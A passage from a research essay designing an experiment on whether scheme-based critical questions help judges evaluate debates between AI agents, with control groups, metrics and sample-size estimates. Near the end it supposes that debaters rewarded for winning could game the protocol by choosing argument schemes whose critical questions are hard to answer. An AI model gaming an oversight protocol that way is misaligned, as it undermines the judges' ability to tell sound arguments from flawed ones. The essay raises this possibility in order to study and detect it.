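Comparing results across existing studies won't show whether critical questions help. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen design decisions in any debate between AI agents. These decisions interact, and papers often don't state them. A test of critical questions therefore has to keep all the other design decisions the same.

The simplest version would use finished debates. Two strong models argue about factual questions whose answers the researchers know and the judges probably don't. Different groups of judges then read exactly the same transcripts, with different instructions:

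| Group | What the judges receive with the transcript |
|---|---|
| Free rebuttal | An instruction to choose the answer with the better support |
| Generic checklist | The same general questions for every debate, such as whether the premises have evidence |
| Scheme questions | The critical questions for the schemes in that debate |

Judges with scheme questions might do better than judges with none only because any list makes people slow down and read carefully, so the experiment needs the generic checklist as a comparison. The two lists should be about the same length for the same reason. Experts would choose the schemes in advance, so that the experiment tests the questions and not the judges' ability to label arguments. If the questions helped, the researchers could repeat the test with judges or a model choosing the schemes.

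The judges should answer before reading the debate as well as afterwards, because some will already know the answer. The researchers would then measure four things:

- accuracy, the share of final verdicts that are right
- agreement, as Cohen's kappa between judges of the same debate, together with the plain percentage
- time per verdict
- whether the judge can name the flaw in the losing argument

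The last item is included because a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. In the water case, a board member who votes against the switch because she dislikes chemicals reaches the right verdict, but the same reason could lead her to the wrong one in another case.

In half of the debates, the wrong side's argument should have a flaw that the scheme's questions cover, such as an expert speaking outside her field. In the other half, the flaw should be one the questions omit, such as a water test done before the water changed. If the questions raise accuracy on the first half and leave it unchanged on the second, they are useful but incomplete. If judges agree more on both halves but become less accurate on the second, the questions are causing them to overlook the same flaws, and the case for a closed list of questions becomes very weak.

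The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose judges without a list are right 58 per cent of the time, about as often as the people in the October 2026 study. Each group would then need about 360 independent verdicts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 68 per cent, and about 1,500 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 63 per cent. With 100 debates and four judges per debate in each group, the researchers would have 1,200 verdicts in total and could compare 600 pairs of judges within each group. Verdicts on the same debate are not fully independent, so any extra money should be spent on adding debates before adding judges to each debate.

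This version tests only how critical questions affect judges. If the questions also restrict what debaters may say, as in a protocol where debaters must name the scheme of every argument, the transcripts will change. A second stage would therefore need new debates on the same factual questions under each set of rules, with debaters rewarded for winning. These debates would show whether debaters waste turns on pointless critical questions or choose schemes that avoid the ones that are hard to answer. The second stage should follow the first because, if it were run alone and showed an improvement, nobody could tell whether the judging or the debates had improved.

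Model judges could do a trial run cheaply, but people and models responded so differently to ordinary debate that the results for one may not hold for the other. A board that intends to use human judges needs to run the test with them.

The time measurement could change the conclusion about whether scheme questions are worth using. If they make a judge take three times as long, the fair comparison is with three judges who each read the debate once without a list. In the figures at the start of this section, a lone judge is right 70 per cent of the time, so the majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time. The questions would have to raise a single judge's accuracy above 78 per cent to be a better use of the board's time than finding two more judges.
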